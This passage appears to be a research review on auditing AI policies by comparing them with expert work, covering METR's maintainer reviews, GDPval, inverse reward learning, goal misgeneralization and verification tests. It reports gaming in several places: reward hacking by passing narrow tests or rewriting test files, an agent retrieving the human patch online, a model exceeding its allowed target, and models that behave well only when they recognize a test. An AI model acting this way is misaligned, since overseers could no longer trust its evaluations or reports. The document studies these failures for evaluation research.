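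Kalimouttou and colleagues repeated the analysis with an outcome that the treatment could not affect, which was whether a death fell in an odd-numbered or an even-numbered block of time. An apparent benefit would have revealed a bias in the method. Other auditors could use the same check, but it can't detect every hidden reason for a doctor's treatment decision. It would miss the influence of how ill a patient looks, for example, because that has no bearing on whether a death falls in an odd or even block.

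Experts can also judge the options directly. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026), a study of how AI advice affects critical care physicians, experts scored the treatments on a two-dimensional grid for each patient case. Comparing a policy with these scores would give credit for a reasonable dose that no doctor chose. The scores are still opinions about what would work, and doctors disagree about how to treat sepsis.

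Few treatment policies of this kind have reached patients. Frost and colleagues reviewed 50 healthcare studies from 2016 to 2026 that trained policies on past records. Forty-five evaluated their policies only on past data, two used a simulator, and three ran a prospective trial with people.

The AI Clinician's creators planned to introduce it into clinical care in stages. According to the Health Research Authority's *AI Clinician XP1*, a summary of a study that received a favorable ethics opinion in January 2022, the policy would first run in "shadow mode" at two British hospital trusts. Researchers would compare its recommendations with the treatments patients received, but the doctors on duty would not see the recommendations. Shadow mode allows an auditor to ask doctors about a disagreement while they still remember the patient, which could recover some of the reasons missing from old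 records. It cannot show whether patients would have done better under the policy.

In the next study, the policy was to run in real time on bedside computers in four intensive-care units, according to Veeva's *AI Clinician XP2*, a copy of the trial's registration. Another copy, AI Analytics' *AI Clinician XP2*, gives a target of 64 participants and a planned finish in June 2023. As of June 2026, that copy listed the study's status as unknown, and the entry had not changed since February 2023.

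## Language models' work compared with work by human experts

A language model is also a policy. Its state is the text so far, starting with the request, and its action is the next piece of text. When the model works as an *agent*, its actions also include running programs and editing files. Developers train the leading models partly by reinforcement learning. Trying an unproven sepsis policy could kill a patient, but an auditor can ask a language model for a report or a piece of code and throw the result away. The demonstration can be the work a professional produced in response to the same request.

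A professional's finished work gives an auditor less information than a driving log does, because it shows what the professional delivered but not the steps taken or the options rejected. Two good reports on the same subject may share almost no sentences, so checking whether the model's wording matches the expert's would cause even more false alarms than checking whether a planner picks the same lane as the human driver. Auditors can instead ask other professionals whether they would accept the model's work, or whether they prefer it to the expert's.

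### Tests as a proxy reward for software

When developers change a shared program, they usually write unit tests, which run the new code on chosen inputs and check the outputs. These tests also make a convenient reward for a model that edits code. The model gets 1 if all the tests pass and 0 if they don't. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, point out that such checks are objective but narrow. Suppose a function should report whether a year is a leap year, and the tests cover 2023, 2024 and 2025. A program that only checks divisibility by 4 earns the full reward, although it is wrong about 2100. An agent that can edit the test files may also earn the reward by rewriting the tests.

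Tests can also reject good work. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* explains that developers often write tests to check one specific change, so the tests may be too strict for other solutions. For example, a test that expects a particular error message will fail a correct program that words the message differently.

The maintainers who run an open-source project want a proposed change, or patch, to pass the tests, but also to follow the project's conventions, leave everything else working and make sense to whoever has to modify the code next. Their decision to accept ("merge") a patch is therefore closer to the true reward than the test result is.

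### What maintainers would merge

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has compared the two standards twice. METR's *Research Update* (2025) covers 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. The tasks had taken people between 20 minutes and four hours. One was to write a function that cuts up a string without splitting an emoji, and the human developer's patch included 26 tests for it. An agent running Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet could not see the developers' tests, but it passed all the tests for its task in 38% of runs.

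METR's staff then reviewed 15 of the agent's patches and found none that a project could merge as it was. Four had passed the developers' tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, three had formatting or similar faults, two had other problems with code quality, and one didn't do what the task asked. Except for that last fault, the defects were about as common in the four patches that passed as in the 11 that failed, so passing the tests was little evidence that a patch didn't have them. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes to repair each of the four, about a third of the average time the original developers had needed for a whole task.

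Four patches is a very small sample, and METR's staff don't maintain those projects. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) improves on both points. It uses SWE-bench Verified, a popular benchmark of 500 real issues from 12 projects. Four maintainers from three of those projects (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) reviewed 296 patches by five AI models. METR didn't tell them who or what had written each patch, and mixed in 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged.

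The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches, so an agent that worked as well as the original developers would have failed this audit about a third of the time. METR attributes much of the rejection rate to subjective judgment. Many of the rejected patches were probably close to acceptable, since the maintainers rated about 85% of the human patches as at least 80% of the way to being mergeable. The maintainers also worked without the projects' usual automatic checks.

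To allow for this, METR divides each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model whose patches the maintainers accept for 34% of the issues gets an adjusted score of 50%. The models scored an average of 24 percentage points lower with the maintainers than with the automatic tests after this adjustment, and 35 points lower without it. METR concludes that maintainers would reject roughly half of the patches that pass the tests, even after the adjustment.

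The adjustment assumes that reviewers are as likely to reject a good patch by an agent as one by a person. It also depends on a sample of only 47 human patches, so the true acceptance rate could plausibly be anywhere from 55% to 81%, which would put the model in the example at 62% down to 42%. METR's published intervals don't include this uncertainty.

The maintainers rejected some patches because they didn't solve the issue, some because they broke other code, and some for poor code quality. The share rejected for each reason varied by model. Claude Opus 4 solved only slightly more issues to the maintainers' satisfaction than Claude 3.7 Sonnet did, but many more of its unsatisfactory patches passed the tests despite bad code. So an auditor who looked only at test results would have seen a large improvement.

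The gap between test results and maintainers' judgments was 18 points for scikit-learn and 43 for pytest. Only one maintainer reviewed the pytest patches, so it's unclear whether the project or the reviewer was stricter. Overly strict tests seem to have been a minor problem here. Maintainers reviewed patches that had failed the tests for 27 issues and found a valid patch for only one issue. The rate may be higher on other benchmarks, because people had already screened this one for unfair tests.

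METR asked the maintainers to ignore missing tests, which favored the agents because all four of the passing patches from the year before had this defect. But each agent had only one attempt, which put it at a disadvantage, since human developers usually revise a patch after a reviewer comments. The newest model in the study came out in September 2025, so the acceptance rates are probably too low for current models.

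### Deliverables from 44 occupations

OpenAI has made a similar comparison for work that has no unit tests. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark of 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, including lawyers, nurses, film editors and mechanical engineers. The researchers recruited professionals with an average of 14 years' experience to write the tasks from their own work. Each task includes a request, often with reference files, and the deliverable the professional produced. In one example, from the researchers' 2026 presentation of *GDPval*, a concierge at a golf club in Hawaii has to write an illustrated guide to handling reservations. Reviewers checked each task an average of five times before the researchers used it.

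For 220 of the tasks, Patwardhan and colleagues recruited other experts as graders. Each grader saw the request and the reference files, then ranked two or more unlabeled deliverables from people and models. The researchers took three deliverables from each model for each task and had three graders judge each one. This grading is slow. A first review took 109 minutes on average, compared with 404 minutes for an expert to do the task.

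| Model | When reported | Wins or ties against the expert |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | October 2025 | 47.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | April 2026 | 67.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | April 2026 | 80.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | April 2026 | 83.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 84.9% |

Claude Opus 4.1 had the best result in the first round. The later figures come from OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5*. OpenAI gave no GDPval score when it announced GPT-6 Astra later in the year, according to an October 2026 report by the news site EconoTimes.

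A model can get credit on GDPval for work that is better than the expert's, which avoids the kind of false alarm that Bayesian REX raised about the best Breakout player. But the scores count ties along with wins, so they look higher than many readers would expect. If two equally good professionals tied a fifth of the time and otherwise won equally often, each would score 60%, yet the 2026 presentation treats 50% as parity. The research group Epoch AI notes that the public leaderboard also reports wins alone, and an auditor should ask for both figures.

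Human graders agreed with each other 71% of the time, so one expert's preference is weak evidence about a single deliverable, though the noise matters less over hundreds of comparisons. The benchmark's independence is a more lasting concern, because OpenAI built it and sells some of the models it ranks. OpenAI has also published the 220 requests, so developers could train later models on them or on similar tasks.

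### What a win rate hides

A win rate counts a slightly weaker report and a dangerous one as the same loss. Patwardhan and colleagues asked other experts to rate the GPT-5 deliverables that had lost. The most common rating was "acceptable but subpar". About 29% of the ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic". About 3% of all ratings were "catastrophic", a category for work that, for example, gives a wrong diagnosis or recommends fraud. In 23% of the ratings, the new expert thought GPT-5's work was better than the human's.

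GPT-5 lost at most 61% of its comparisons, so the 3% is at most 1.8% of all its deliverables. This excludes catastrophic mistakes in deliverables that won, perhaps because the grader missed them. The experts didn't rate the human deliverables in the same way, so the figures can't show whether professionals make such mistakes less often. A test of this size may also miss rarer mistakes. If a model makes a disastrous error in one deliverable out of 1,000, there is a 52% chance that none of the test's 660 deliverables will contain one.

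A grader's single preference also combines qualities that an auditor may want to separate. Claude Opus 4.1 did especially well on appearance, such as document formatting and slide layout, while GPT-5 did especially well on following instructions and calculating correctly. A grader who didn't check the sums could prefer an attractive spreadsheet with a wrong total to a plain one with the right total.

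The graders may have known which deliverable came from a model. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and xAI's Grok occasionally mentioned its own name. Patwardhan and colleagues removed such clues from file names but not from the work itself. Graders who recognized a model's work could have scored it lower because they distrust AI or higher because AI impresses them, and the published results don't show which happened. An auditor could ask each grader to guess who produced each deliverable, then check whether those who guessed correctly had different preferences.

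### Work that nobody demonstrated

GDPval covers work that people do at a computer and can specify in advance. It leaves out physical work, tasks that require proprietary software or communication with other people, and tasks that depend heavily on unwritten knowledge. The model gets all the context at the start, although finding out what a client wants is often a large part of the job. When Patwardhan and colleagues cut the prompts to 42% of their original length, mainly by removing hints about where to find data and how to approach the task, GPT-5 did worse.

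A model with a high win rate can therefore still do poorly in an actual workplace. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met Epoch's standard for an employee, including the two in the title, which have the highest scores on Epoch's index of AI capabilities. The tasks and the standard come from a single organization, but the comparison covers some of what a benchmark of self-contained tasks leaves out.

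Demonstrations drawn from finished work contain little evidence about when a model should stop and say that it can't do something, which limits any audit based on them. Professionals supply examples of jobs they accepted and completed, and are less likely to include requests they refused or jobs that turned out to be impossible.

### An acceptable result from a bad process

In METR's first study, the agent sometimes found the human developer's patch online, even though that patch was the demonstration meant for checking the agent's work. The agent's own patch could then pass the tests, and a reviewer who saw only the code might have approved it. METR discovered this by reading records of the agent's actions, and excluded those runs. Because the projects are public, a model could also have memorized a patch during training, which such records would not reveal.

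Wang, Tian and colleagues describe the same problem in mathematics. If the checker looks only at the answer, a model that works it out gets the same reward as one that guesses it and then invents the reasoning. Comparing the model's answer with an expert's doesn't distinguish the two cases either.

Developers can test the process separately. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a test of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task goes beyond the target it is allowed to work on. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, did so 48% of the time without the safeguards OpenAI uses in its products, and GPT-6 Astra never did. This test needs no demonstration because the limits of the task are written down. For subtler questions, such as whether a model should contact a client before changing a figure, an auditor would need recordings of experts at work as well as the documents they produced.

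### Inferring what a model was trained to do

An auditor can also infer the model's objective from its outputs. In *Insights from the Inverse*, Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024) did this with two small language models, with 70 million and 410 million parameters. They trained each model to avoid toxic language, using a toxicity classifier as the reward. They then tried to reconstruct the reward from the trained model's behavior, without the classifier.

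They treated the trained model's non-toxic outputs as expert demonstrations, and toxic outputs from the model before this training as examples of what to avoid. The inferred reward for an output o is

R(o) = w · h(o) + b

where h(o) is a list of numbers that represents the text inside the original model, and w and b are the values to learn. Training adjusts them so that the non-toxic text in each pair gets the higher reward, with a heavier penalty when the order is wrong. On 500 test sentences, half of them toxic, the inferred reward identified the toxic ones with an accuracy of 84% for the smaller model and 89% for the larger. Guessing would have given 50%. When the original training had gone badly, accuracy for the smaller model fell to that level, so a low figure could warn an auditor that the training hadn't worked.

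Joselowitz and colleagues also used the inferred rewards to train new models. For the smaller model, the original training had reduced the probability of toxic output on one benchmark from 12.4% to 6.7%, and training on the inferred reward reduced it to 6.2%. For the larger model, the original training had reduced it from 23.7% to 22.2%, and training on the inferred reward reduced it to 22.3%. The larger model's result is weak evidence for the method because there was so little improvement to reproduce.

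Many different rewards fitted the outputs about equally well. The researchers saved a version of the reward after each of 60 rounds of training. Eight versions for the smaller model classified text about equally well, but some gave large rewards for harmless text and others gave large penalties for toxic text. These differences matter when a model has to trade one aim against another. For example, two inferred rewards might both separate plainly toxic text from plainly harmless text, but disagree about whether a useful reply containing a mild insult is better than a polite but useless one.

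Joselowitz and colleagues consider this variety a strength because a developer can choose the version that suits the task. An auditor cannot choose this way and has to report what the evidence supports. The Bayesian version by Bou and colleagues suits auditing better because it shows where the possible rewards differ.

Both projects aimed to explain what a model had learned, so their "expert" was the trained model itself. A reward inferred only from the model's outputs cannot show whether the model's objective is the right one. An auditor could infer a second reward from professionals' work on the same requests, then inspect the cases that the two rewards rank differently. The auditor would still need to know roughly what to look for. Joselowitz and colleagues knew that the reward concerned toxicity and chose their sentences accordingly. Prompts about insults would not reveal that a coding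 model had learned to satisfy tests without solving the problem.

### Critics that tell expert work from model work

A *critic* is a model trained to tell which of two answers came from an expert and which from the model. It needs only pairs of answers to the same requests, so nobody has to write tests or grade anything. One common design gives each answer a score f and sets

P(answer A is the expert's) = 1 / (1 + exp(f(B) − f(A)))

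If answer A scores 2 points higher than answer B, the critic assigns an 88% probability that A is the expert's. Training raises the scores of the experts' answers and lowers those of the other answers. The discriminator that Laidlaw and colleagues used to compare two driving policies works similarly.

Researchers build critics, which are models trained to distinguish a language model's answers from an expert's, mainly to train language models. The language model gets a reward when the critic classifies its answer as an expert's, the critic then trains on the new answers, and the process repeats. This provides a reward for tasks such as writing, which have no automatic test. Because the language model was trained against this critic, the critic's classifications are no longer independent evidence. An auditor would have to train a new critic after the language model was finished, and hold back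 some requests to test the new critic.

If the new critic does no better than chance on those requests, either the model's work resembles the experts' or the critic is too weak to detect the difference. GDPval has only 30 tasks for each occupation, which may be too few to train a good critic. If the critic does much better than chance, the model's work differs from the experts', but the difference may not be a fault. Suppose 60% of a model's answers contain an em dash and 10% of the experts' do. A critic that attributed the answer with an em dash to the model, and guessed when both answers or neither had one, would be right 75% of the time. A critic would also flag the model's answers if they were recognizably better than any expert's.

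GDPval's automatic grader avoids that error because Patwardhan and colleagues trained it to predict which deliverable experts would prefer, rather than who had made it. It agreed with human graders 66% of the time, not far below the 71% agreement between humans. However, because it was trained on the graders' preferences, it may share their bias toward good layout or their failure to check sums. A critic doesn't depend on those preferences and could detect a difference that no grader had noticed. An auditor could use the critic to choose which answers to show experts, starting with those it tells apart most easily, and ask the experts whether the difference matters.

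## Agents that match every demonstration and still pursue the wrong goal

A critic can compare a policy's work with an expert's only on the requests in its sample. The policy may match the expert perfectly on those requests because it pursues a different goal that happens to call for the same behavior. The best-known example comes from CoinRun, a video game that *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced. A character starts at the far left of a level and has to get past monsters and other obstacles to a coin at the far right. Only the coin earns a reward. The level ends when the character collects the coin, dies or reaches 1,000 steps.

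In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) rewarded an agent for reaching a coin in a video game. They trained it for 200 million steps on 100,000 computer-generated levels, always with the coin at the right-hand end. When tested on levels with the coin in a random reachable place, the agent still dodged monsters and jumped over obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. They call this *goal misgeneralization*, meaning that an agent keeps its skills in new situations but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. It differs from reward hacking because the reward was correct, and the agent scored badly on it when the coin was elsewhere.

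An agent that runs to the right collects some coins by accident. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, repeated the experiment and measured how many. Their agent collected the moved coin in 59.1% of 50,000 levels, while a crude program that chose at random among three ways of moving right collected it in 55.5%. With so many levels, chance can't explain the gap, but Armstrong and colleagues think the agent may just have been better at avoiding monsters and getting unstuck. In one of their examples, it jumps against the right-hand wall forever with the coin in view behind it. Langosco and colleagues used a different baseline, the rate at which an agent would touch an invisible coin, and their agent did somewhat better, so the coin may have influenced it slightly.

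When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels, the agent ran past it far less often. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that spreading the coins over the rightmost 20% of the level was enough for the agent to find them anywhere.

### What an audit of the original levels would have found

Langosco and colleagues didn't compare their agent with human players, but demonstrations from the original levels could not have revealed the fault. A person who wants the coin and an agent that heads for the end of the level both run to the right, so they would choose much the same actions and spend their time in much the same places. Inferring the players' aims wouldn't help either, because a reward for the coin and a reward for reaching the end fit every recording equally well.

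If an auditor thought of moving the coin in a simulator, Brown and Niekum's 95% bound would be high, which would serve as a warning. If the two rewards are equally probable at the start, they are still equally probable after the original recordings, and in the new levels the agent has a high policy loss under one of them. But the bound would also be high for an agent that went straight for the coin, since that agent does badly under the other reward. To tell the two agents apart, the auditor would need to see a person play a level with a moved coin.

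The auditor would also need to watch the agent in several such levels. If it collects the coin 59% of the time, it has a 93% chance of missing at least one coin in five levels. But a miss doesn't prove that the agent has the wrong goal, because an agent that wants the coin can still die on the way. The auditor can learn more from what the agent does after it has safely passed the coin.

Armstrong and colleagues used a method that automatically looks for situations where possible goals differ. Their agent recorded images from 50 levels with moved coins, without receiving any reward. The method then produced two rewards that fitted the original levels but differed on the new images, one for getting the coin and one for reaching the end. A person could identify the intended reward by choosing between two pictures. After more training on the chosen reward, the agent collected 71.7% of the moved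 coins. The method is proprietary and the company that owns it ran the test, but an auditor could copy the general approach of finding where two plausible rewards differ and asking a person which is intended.

### How rare the separating situations can be

The 2% figure from CoinRun doesn't hold for every game. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, trained agents in three small maze games and varied the share of levels that separated the right goal from a wrong one. In one game, a mouse should find cheese that is usually in the top left corner, so a level separates the goals if the cheese is elsewhere. In this game and one with keys and chests, ordinary training produced agents with the wrong goal until about 10% of the levels separated the goals. In the third game, about 1% was enough.

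If 1% of the levels have the cheese outside the corner, a mouse that always runs to the corner could still pass a held-out test that requires 95% agreement.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues also tried training methods that search for levels where the agent's policy loss is high and train on them more often. The most flexible of these methods worked in all three games when it calculated the best possible score exactly, even if only one level in 100,000 separated the goals. With a more realistic estimate of the best score, it did worse than ordinary training in the game with keys and chests. An auditor could run a similar search against a finished policy, but would need to know the right reward in unusual levels, and demonstrations usually don't provide that information.

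The wrong goal can also come from an earlier stage of training. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to find an object of a particular color and shape in a maze. Most of the agents trained on one object and then on another. Brown and Young then offered each agent 276 different pairs of objects and recorded which object in each pair it reached first.

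Training did not determine most of these choices, but they were fairly consistent. A single score for each object predicted the more frequent choice in 89.7% of the pairs that Brown and Young had left out when calculating the scores. Features of the first object still attracted agents after training on the second. An auditor with demonstrations of only the final task would have no reason to test for the earlier goal.

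### Rewards as overlapping half-spaces

Goal misgeneralization is possible because many rewards make the same behavior optimal. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) includes a general proof that an agent trained in an environment that is ambiguous between two goals may pursue the wrong one in other environments.

In *Value Alignment Verification*, Brown and colleagues use a small grid to show which rewards fit a given policy. Each cell is white or gray, so the reward has two weights, w₀ for white and w₁ for gray, and every possible reward is a point on a plane. The policy is optimal if, in each state s, the action a that it takes is at least as good as every alternative b:

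w · (Φ(s, a) − Φ(s, b)) ≥ 0

Here Φ(s, a) is the discounted number of visits to each kind of cell if the robot takes action a and then follows the policy. Each inequality rules out the rewards on one side of a line through the origin. The other side is a *half-space*, and the rewards consistent with the policy are those that lie in every half-space.

As an invented example that ignores the discount, suppose the robot detours over four white cells when it could have crossed one white cell and one gray cell. Then 4w₀ ≥ w₀ + w₁, so w₁ ≤ 3w₀. It also goes straight to the exit when it could have crossed an extra white cell, so w₀ ≤ 0. The weights (w₀, w₁) that satisfy both inequalities form a wedge that contains both (−1, −4) and (−1, −100). These rewards lead to the same behavior in this layout, but not in a grid where avoiding one gray cell means crossing 50 more white ones.

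The edges of the wedge are also consistent with the policy. With weights of (0, −1), white cells carry no penalty, so the robot could take the demonstrated route or keep moving over white cells forever. With (0, 0), every behavior is optimal.

The same approach explains CoinRun. Let w_c be the weight on collecting the coin and w_e the weight on reaching the end. In the original levels, a player gets both or neither, so demonstrations establish only that w_c + w_e ≥ 0. An agent that cares only about the end has weights (0, 1), which satisfy this condition. So do the weights (−1, 2), which penalize the coin. More recordings of these levels would only repeat the same inequality. But suppose a level has a coin halfway along, and taking it ends the level. A single demonstration of a person taking that coin instead of running to the end would add w_c ≥ w_e, which rules out both of these rewards.

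### A short test made of chosen questions

The highway audit weighted the remaining rewards by their likelihood. Brown and colleagues instead look for a few questions to check whether a robot's reward is acceptable. They call a robot exactly aligned if its policy loss under the human's reward is zero in every state. They also assume the robot is rational, meaning it always takes an action that is best under its own reward.

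A rational robot is exactly aligned if every policy that is best under its reward is also best under the human's. To guarantee this, the test has to exclude the edges of the wedge, so each ≥ becomes >. In the invented layout, a robot with weights of (−1, −4) would pass and one with (0, −1) would fail. Brown and colleagues shorten the test by removing the many inequalities that follow from others. The auditor can use the same test on any robot.

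In one example, a robot has to cross an island to an exit worth 50 points. It loses 1 point for each white cell it crosses and 50 for each water cell. Two questions are enough to prove alignment: whether the robot prefers going to the exit over crossing more white cells, and whether it prefers white cells to water.

The number of questions depends on what the auditor can ask about. In the table, k is the number of features and d is the largest number of states one action can lead to.

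| What the auditor can ask for | Questions needed |
|---|---|
| The robot's reward weights | 1 |
| Its reward in chosen states | At most k |
| The total reward it expects from chosen states and actions | At most k(d + 1) |
| Which of two trajectories it prefers | Varies (two on the island) |

If there are eight features and each action leads to at most three states, the auditor would need at most 32 questions about expected reward. The auditor can prove exact alignment with any of the four kinds of question, but only if the robot is rational, its reward is a weighted sum of features that the auditor knows, and its answers reflect the reward it acts on. Most finished policies can't report a reward.

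An auditor who can only observe actions cannot prove exact alignment in any finite number of observations. A policy may choose its actions partly at random, so it can act correctly every time by luck. A delivery robot with a 1% chance of pushing through any given bus queue has about a 0.004% chance of behaving well at all of 1,000 queues. More observations lower that probability, but never to zero. An auditor who could read the policy's probabilities directly could check a small grid state by state, but a city street has far too many states to check this way.

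Observing actions can still provide good evidence if the auditor chooses the situations well. Brown and colleagues compared three ways of choosing them:

- states where the best action is much better than the average one
- states along routes that would be especially useful for teaching the reward
- states that correspond to the inequalities left after removing the redundant ones

None of these tests can fail an exactly aligned robot, so all their errors are missed faults.

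The tests covered random grids of different sizes and robots with randomly chosen rewards. Asking for reward weights or preferences caught every misaligned robot. The teaching routes missed a few. The states based on inequalities required fewer questions but missed more. Choosing states by the advantage of the best action required many more questions, and the number grew with the size of the grid even when the reward was no more complicated. Requiring a larger advantage shortened that test but missed more misaligned robots.

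### Driving preferences from a program and from people

In a simulated driving experiment, Brown and colleagues no longer assumed that the human can write down a reward. A program shows the human pairs of trajectories, asks which one in each pair is better, and estimates a reward from the answers. It then selects questions for testing a robot, leaving out those where the two trajectories are almost equally good, because an acceptable robot might answer those differently from the human.

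When a simulated human answered the questions, the best tests classified every reward correctly, whereas guessing would have been right about half the time. One of these tests used only six of the 100 answered questions. Collecting more than 50 answers improved accuracy very little.

In a small pilot study, Brown and colleagues gave their own preferences, and the best accuracy was 72%. Keeping the close questions caused more false alarms, and dropping too many questions caused more missed faults. The 72% is uncertain because they judged whether each reward was acceptable by looking at only one trajectory it led to. That trajectory might look sensible even if the reward would cause bad driving in situations it didn't reach.

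Both driving experiments also tested reward functions instead of finished driving policies, and calculated the answers to the questions from those functions. The results show that a few well-chosen questions can distinguish good rewards from bad ones, but not that a driving policy's answers would predict how it drives.

### Two environments for an infinite family

A robot that passes a test in one environment may still fail in another. Brown and colleagues prove that an auditor who can build any environment needs only two test environments to check a rational robot across an infinite family of environments. These must all have the same states and human reward, but their layouts and available actions can differ.

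The proof first rescales the human's reward so that the worst state is worth 0 and the best is worth 1. In both test environments, a robot in any state in between can either stay there forever or take a gamble that leads to the best state with some probability and otherwise to the worst.

For example, a state might be worth 0.6, with a tolerance of 0.05. In one environment, the gamble has a 55% chance of reaching the best state, so the robot should stay. In the other, the chance is 65%, so it should gamble. If the robot makes both choices correctly, the state must be worth between 0.55 and 0.65 under its own rescaled reward. If it chooses correctly in every state of both environments, its reward is within 0.05 of the human's everywhere. With a discount of 0.9, its policy loss is then at most 1, on a scale that runs to 10, in every environment in the family.

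The theorem counts each environment as one question, but the auditor needs the robot's choice in every state. A world with a million states would require nearly two million choices. The proof also divides by the difference between the robot's highest and lowest rewards, so it doesn't apply to a robot that is indifferent to everything, and such a robot could pass by luck.

The gambles are also hard to build outside a simulator. To test a delivery robot on a street, the auditor would have to be able to move it instantly from a bus queue to the best or worst situation in its world. The worst situation would presumably involve an injured person.

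### Agents that don't fit the assumptions

The CoinRun agent isn't rational in the required sense. One part of it chooses actions, and another estimates how much reward is still to come. When Langosco and colleagues made the wall at the end of the level permeable, the agent ran through it each of the 114 times it got there. Yet its estimates of future reward were highest just before the wall, and they were no higher when a coin was visible. An auditor who asked about expected reward would correctly learn that the coin didn't matter, but would wrongly predict that the agent would stop at the wall.

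Brown and Young's agents were closer to rational, since one score per object predicted most of their choices. But the scores predicted the wrong choice for about a tenth of the held-out pairs, which is too many errors for a proof that extrapolates from a few questions to every situation.

An auditor may also have the wrong list of features. In another experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then offered it a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89% of the time, so it followed color more than shape. Brown and Young's agents tended to follow shape more than color. An auditor who assumed that either result applied to every agent would ask the wrong questions about some of them.

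Brown and colleagues respond that the features can be complicated ones that a neural network has learned, and that some robots can detect when their features don't explain what a person wants. They add that a test may still be useful when the features match only approximately. They consider their pilot study a hint of this, though its accuracy of 72% is only modest support.

### Policies that recognize a test

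A policy that behaves well only during tests can still be rational if its reward depends on a feature the auditor left out, such as whether the situation looks like a test. Such a policy could answer all six driving questions correctly and drive badly afterwards.

Santos-Grueiro (2026) proves in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* that if a policy can respond to signs of a test, a finite set of behavioral tests cannot establish that it is aligned. The tests can show only that it belongs to a group of policies that behave well under the test conditions. As an example, he trained a small language model that complied perfectly when the prompt clearly signaled an evaluation but behaved differently when the prompt only implied one.

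In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to respond to multiple-choice questions as one of two characters. "Alice" answers questions labeled A and refuses those labeled B, and "Bob" does the reverse. The model played each character about half the time. They then rewarded it for correct answers to questions labeled A. After this training, it played Alice almost every time, and its accuracy rose from 40% to 63% on questions labeled A and fell from 40% to zero when the same questions were labeled B.

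An auditor with expert answers only to questions labeled A would have seen an improvement. One question labeled B would have revealed the fault, but the auditor would have had to know that the label mattered. Barzdukas and colleagues created this fault on purpose, so the experiment shows that it can happen but doesn't measure how often. They also cite extensive evidence that leading language models can distinguish artificial tests from real use.

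Another model was built to respond to dates. Training it on tasks from 2025 improved its performance on those tasks, but it still performed poorly on tasks from 2026 and 2027. Further training on tasks from 2026 did not fix its performance on tasks from 2027. An audit based on demonstrations would have trouble detecting this kind of fault, because every demonstration was recorded in the past.

Santos-Grueiro concludes that auditors need information from inside the model as well as its behavior. For small policies, this information can be fairly easy to get. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) describes a policy written as a decision tree, which a person can read. The tree solved a grid in which the goal was always in the top right corner and the lava never moved, but a reader could see that it had not learned the general goal. An auditor who can read such a tree knows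 which objects to move in the next test without having to see the policy fail first.
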